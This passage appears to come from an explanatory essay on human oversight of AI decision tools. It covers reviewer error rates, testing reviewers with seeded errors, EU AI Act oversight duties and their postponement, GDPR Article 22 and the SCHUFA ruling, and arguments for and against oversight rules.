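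| Rule for rejecting a recommendation | Errors missed (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 90 | 87% |
| Either of two can reject | 16 | 171 | 81% |
| Both must reject | 64 | 9 | 93% |
| A third settles disagreements | 35 | 25 | 94% |

Requiring a second person to approve overrides adds little work, because that person sees only the 150 cases where the first reviewer rejected the AI's recommendation. The second person can restore correct recommendations but can't catch errors the first reviewer accepted. With RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, a second person must validate any change to the risk rating, and officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, according to Agudo and colleagues. The extra step may discourage overrides, but that figure alone can't show how much.

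Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Beck and colleagues warn that people who see the same AI suggestion may make the same errors, so their agreement can make the work look better than it is. The second reviewer should therefore judge the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Even then, a third opinion may not settle the matter. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training checked 40 data analyses for major errors, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had written them. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

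The second reviewer could also be another AI. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling the systems' findings would probably increase. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. A person might therefore catch some omissions that an AI checker misses, though the two studies used very different tasks.

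### Choosing reviewers by attitude

Beck and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' attitudes and selecting a diverse group. Their results give an employer little reason to hire only sceptics, because the sceptics' advantage over other reviewers would probably disappear if the AI were more accurate. If an employer used a questionnaire to choose reviewers, applicants would also have a reason to give the answers they thought the employer wanted.

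Pairing a sceptic with an enthusiast could make the two reviewers' mistakes less alike, but Beck and colleagues tested individuals, not mixed teams. The results would also depend on how the pair settles disagreements. If either reviewer can reject an AI decision alone, all of the sceptic's needless rejections take effect, whereas if both must agree to reject it, the enthusiast can block the sceptic's correct rejections. Employers can learn more about how well someone reviews by measuring it directly than by asking what they think of AI.

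### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports already use this method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts images of guns, bombs and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require this software. The images give security officers practice with threats they would otherwise rarely see and help airports identify officers who miss too many.

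Suppose a recruiter catches 12 of 20 seeded errors. The estimate of *u* is 8/20, or 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. A colleague who caught 15 might be no better. Narrowing the margin to ten points either way would take about 90 seeded errors. An employer could get a useful estimate sooner for a whole team. Ten reviewers with 20 different errors each would give a margin of about seven points, enough to compare two procedures if the difference between them is large.

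The employer also needs to test the recruiter on recommendations that an independent expert has confirmed as correct, because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 seeded errors. If the employer just assumed that ordinary recommendations were correct, rejecting a real error would count against the recruiter. If the recruiter rejects 18 of 180 confirmed recommendations, *o* is 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%. That range includes 6.7%, the break-even rate in the earlier worked example, so even 200 test cases would not quite be enough to tell whether this recruiter improves on the AI.

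Seeded errors should also resemble the system's real failures in kind and difficulty. In the emissions experiment, misspelled numbers were much easier to catch than misapplied reporting rules, so a test made up of misspellings would greatly underestimate *u*. The employer must also withdraw each seeded error before anyone acts on it, or a real applicant could lose an interview because a reviewer missed the error.

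Reviewers who know that tests occur, but not which cases are tests, may stay more alert. They may also reject anything doubtful, especially if they face consequences for missing a seeded error but not for rejecting a correct answer. If the tests look artificial, reviewers can learn to spot them and do well on them without checking real cases any more carefully. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that some of the inserted threat images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

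Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss seeded errors. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Reviewers might then adjust their decisions to raise their scores, much as freelancers relied less on a helpful AI when a prospective employer could see how often they followed it. Scoring wrongful rejections as well as missed errors would reduce the incentive to reject too much. Showing reviewers the seeded errors they missed would also give them prompt evidence that they had accepted a wrong recommendation, which most never get from real cases.

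## What the law requires of human overseers

Oversight laws mostly regulate the conditions in which reviewers work, such as their training and their power to override the AI, rather than how well they perform, which seeded errors measure. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements.

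The AI Act's main oversight duties cover high-risk systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring and asylum decisions, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The stated reasons were delays in writing the technical standards that companies need and in setting up national authorities.

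### Who has to do what

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The deployer is usually the reviewer's employer.

| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support staff's AI literacy | February 2025 (current wording since 27 July 2026) |
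| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

Some systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. The duties will apply to a hiring tool that is on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold after that date, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore use an old tool for years without meeting Article 26. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

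The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to give reviewers certain abilities, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override an output or decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Providers can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

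A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Since either person can block a match, the rule should stop more false matches but also reject more correct ones. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm in any of these settings.

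Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must choose reviewers and ensure they have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Employers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart doesn't show whether the person assigned has the time or skill to do the job.

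Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place no separate duty on the reviewer. An employer may discipline a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, but the Act's fines for breaching these articles apply to providers and deployers. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 4 already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level. EU lawmakers said the original duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the AI Act's definition of literacy, which covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities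 and risks. A general course could meet that definition without teaching staff how a particular hiring tool fails.

### How well the duties fit the evidence

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. In experiments, neither warnings nor AI training fully protected people from wrong advice, and a reviewer can't identify a wrong recommendation just by knowing that people rely too much on machines. Article 14's requirement that reviewers understand the system's limitations is more promising because it could lead providers to describe specific failures.

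Article 26 requires "necessary" training without saying what it should contain. An employer could show reviewers slides or have them practise on the system's actual failures, which is the approach with the strongest evidence. Practice would have to cover the main ways the system fails, because the Berlin simulator experiments suggest that the benefits of practising on one type of failure may not carry over to another.

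Overseers need the authority to override an AI system, but that authority doesn't guarantee good oversight. The bail judges had full authority and mostly used it to make worse decisions than the algorithm would have. The Polish job counsellors could change the software's categories but almost never did. The child-protection teams did better with information that the algorithm lacked and time to discuss it. Article 26's reference to "support" could cover both the information and the time, and it may be the article's most useful word if regulators interpret it that way.

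The Act also makes companies responsible for oversight without requiring them to hold individual reviewers accountable. This fits the evidence reasonably well. In the hiring experiment, reminding people of their legal responsibility did not clearly improve their checking, and fear of blame can make following the AI the safer choice. An employer might still respond to the Act by making reviewers sign for every decision, which would shift some of the pressure onto them without helping them find errors.

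### Algorithm aversion, job threat and fear of blame

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier say they believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The term was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, and the scholars found little in the legislative record to explain why lawmakers chose only this bias.

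The law's omission of algorithm aversion could push providers toward encouraging doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider might comply this way, for example by designing a system that displays messages that its output may be unreliable. In the earlier worked example, a warning reduced missed errors from 40 to 30 but led to about 50 more needless overrides. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a needless override. The harm from the extra overrides would fall on the deployer and the people affected by the decisions, not the provider.

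Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake. If the main purpose of oversight is to keep decisions in human hands, wrongly rejecting the AI's advice is less worrying than wrongly following it. This makes sense when an AI recommends arresting someone, but less sense when it recommends interviewing an applicant, who loses out if the advice is rejected. Other parts of Article 14 could still cover aversion, since oversight that routinely overturns correct decisions is hard to call effective, and a reviewer who dismisses good output has arguably not interpreted it correctly.

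The Act does less to address reviewers' sense that AI threatens their jobs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that suit the role. Articles 14 and 26 deal mainly with the first two. A reviewer can have both and still withhold corrections because the AI is learning from them. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty covers only workers who will be subject to the system. A recruiter who reviews a system's verdicts on outside applicants is not obviously one of them.

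Article 26 may also cover fear of blame, because someone who expects punishment for an override arguably lacks the "authority" it requires, but the Act does not say so. By contrast, the European Union's Platform Work Directive explicitly protects people who oversee automated decisions at companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery services. These overseers must have authority to override the decisions and protection from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

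This protection would help a reviewer whose manager dislikes overrides, but not one who expects to be made redundant once the AI improves, since that dismissal would not be a punishment for overseeing the system. It may also do little about subtler penalties, such as a reputation for being difficult. The AI Act allows member states to pass laws and encourage collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, so unions and employers could extend similar protection to recruiters, caseworkers and other reviewers without waiting for the EU to amend Article 14.

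### Proving that a reviewer was unaware

A duty to make people aware of a bias is difficult to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do judge states of mind, such as criminal intent, but a provider could argue that it only has to enable awareness, for instance with a paragraph in the manual, and is not responsible for whether the reviewer actually becomes aware of the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that nobody can judge effectiveness without checking whether the measures worked. They also argue that deployers should share the duty, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias. As employers, deployers control the workload, training and working environment that contribute to this bias, while the provider controls only the product and its instructions. On this view, automation bias among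 reviewers is evidence that the companies failed to meet their obligations.

It is also hard to prove that the bias occurred. One wrong decision does not prove it, since the reviewer may have made the same mistake without the AI. Researchers identify automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating a workplace for a court case would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

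Time stamps would expose a reviewer who approved 300 applications in ten minutes. They are less useful in ordinary cases, because an expert may work quickly and a slow reviewer may still overlook the evidence. An employer that keeps its logs for only the minimum six months may also have deleted them by the time a rejected applicant brings a claim after a year.

Even with full records, the parties may disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example, drawn from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring process as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails the provider's test, though with numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. The employer might still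 consider the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which does not depend on the 80% threshold.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They suggested using the standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU amended it a year later but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The standards are late, so there may still be time to include the proposal. Laux and Ruschemeier think it might be best to test each oversight arrangement for bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive.

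A standard could also require employers to test reviewers regularly with planted errors and recommendations confirmed to be correct, so that nobody would have to establish what a reviewer was thinking. The results would not show whether automation bias, poor training or a confusing screen was to blame, but a regulator may not need to know the cause to judge whether oversight works. The employer would also have evidence before anyone was harmed. Such tests would be harder to run in hiring, where there is often no agreed right answer.

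These requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk category. Providers can exempt some systems used in sensitive areas if their own assessment finds no significant risk. One ground for exemption covers tools that compare a person's completed decisions with earlier patterns and are not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". For example, software might flag a teacher's marks as unusually harsh. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the teacher may defer to the software anyway, so the exemption depends on the kind of careful review that automation bias undermines. Providers cannot use the exemption for a system listed as high-risk if it profiles individuals, as many hiring and credit tools do, which limits the exemption's reach.

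### When a person's involvement counts

Data-protection laws give people rights when a decision has too little human involvement, rather than specifying how reviewers should work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. These are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

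The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

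If the court had accepted that argument, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, claimed it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that this ruling rested on a factual finding that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so people do not have to invoke it to be protected.

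The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not examine how carefully the lender's staff had reviewed it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling more broadly. In their view, a decision can count as automated even if a person had the power to change it and the companies complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. If a recruiter has completed the training and has full authority but rejects almost everyone with a low score, the decision might therefore still fall under Article 22.

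It is hard to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants may be following the score blindly, or its staff may have studied each file and agreed with an accurate score. To find out, the lender could ask staff to assess a sample of applications without the score, then show them the score and count how often they change their decisions.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with a test of "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and the government can make regulations that define what counts as meaningful. Under California's more specific privacy regulations, a person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it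 along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

| | If a person is not sufficiently involved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited, apart from the three exceptions | In force |
| UK | Generally allowed if people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision; stricter for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
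| California | The business must give notice, explain the decision on request and usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal | In force since January 2026; businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |

The EU's rules on automated decisions may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one that would make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract. The amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus was published in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

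California's test fits the field evidence best because it requires the reviewer to consider other information as well as the AI's output, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the review improves decisions. All three laws also give companies a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role, since a decision with enough human involvement is exempt from the rules in the table. By contrast, a high-risk system under the AI Act must still meet the Act's other requirements when it has a human reviewer. California's employment discrimination rules also apply to software that only helps a person decide, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer.

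### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that they all depended on people reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they usually cannot do.

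Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might not be able to defend an inaccurate or discriminatory algorithm can say that the algorithm only advises and a person decides. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score whose workings were secret, partly because judges kept their discretion. It also required written warnings about the score's limitations. Later evidence suggests that neither warnings nor judges' discretion is a dependable safeguard.

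Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the earlier worked example, a trial on cases with known answers would show that human review made decisions less accurate. The agency would then have to redesign the review, show that it prevented the most harmful errors, or justify it in another way.

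The proposal addresses a weakness in the AI Act, which requires companies to enable effective oversight but does not clearly require them to test it with the people who will carry it out. It also fits what Gaudeul and colleagues call systemic oversight, which means ensuring the AI is fair before anyone uses it. Their experiment suggested that reviewers cannot be relied on to correct a discriminatory AI afterwards.

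However, human decision-makers do not have to pass a similar test, so a strict burden of proof could block an imperfect improvement and leave a bad process in place. In the child-protection trial, access to a risk score appeared to reduce injuries, but nobody could have known that without trying the score somewhere. Green's proposal would therefore have to allow limited trials. It also depends on public approval, which suits a government agency better than a private employer choosing hiring software.

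### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Defenders of oversight can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person involved, for example on grounds of dignity. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge can understand what a sentence means and, unlike a machine, could one day be a defendant. If this is right, replacing the judge with a more accurate algorithm would lose something of value.

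This argument is strongest for decisions such as criminal punishment and weaker for tasks such as sorting expense claims. It also requires a human to consider the case seriously, and someone who spends 20 seconds approving a defendant's score has not done that. The experiment with German bank customers suggests that such a token review could still make the decision easier to accept.

A related argument is that someone should be able to explain a decision and take responsibility for it. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons and challenge them, and the employer cannot simply blame the computer. But if the recruiter did not understand the score or had no real chance to question it, holding them responsible puts them in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for something they did not control. The responsibility then belongs with whoever chose the system and set the conditions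 for review. Articles 14 and 26 are consistent with this, since they place the legal duties on companies.

The argument from contestability has more practical support, because letting people challenge decisions could also make the decisions more accurate. Someone who appeals can point out that the software missed a qualification or confused them with another person. Appeals may also direct the reviewer to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI in the worked example makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and that 50 people with wrong decisions and 50 with correct ones appeal. The same reviewer, who misses 40% of errors and rejects 10% of correct decisions, would fix 30 errors and overturn five correct decisions. Accuracy would rise from 90% to 92.5%, whereas reviewing every decision lowered it to 87%.

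Appeals would leave many errors in place. People rarely challenge a mistake in their favour, and those with the least time, money or confidence may not challenge one that harms them. People also need to know that there is something to challenge. From December 2027, Article 26 will require employers to tell job applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but this may not apply to older systems whose design has not changed.
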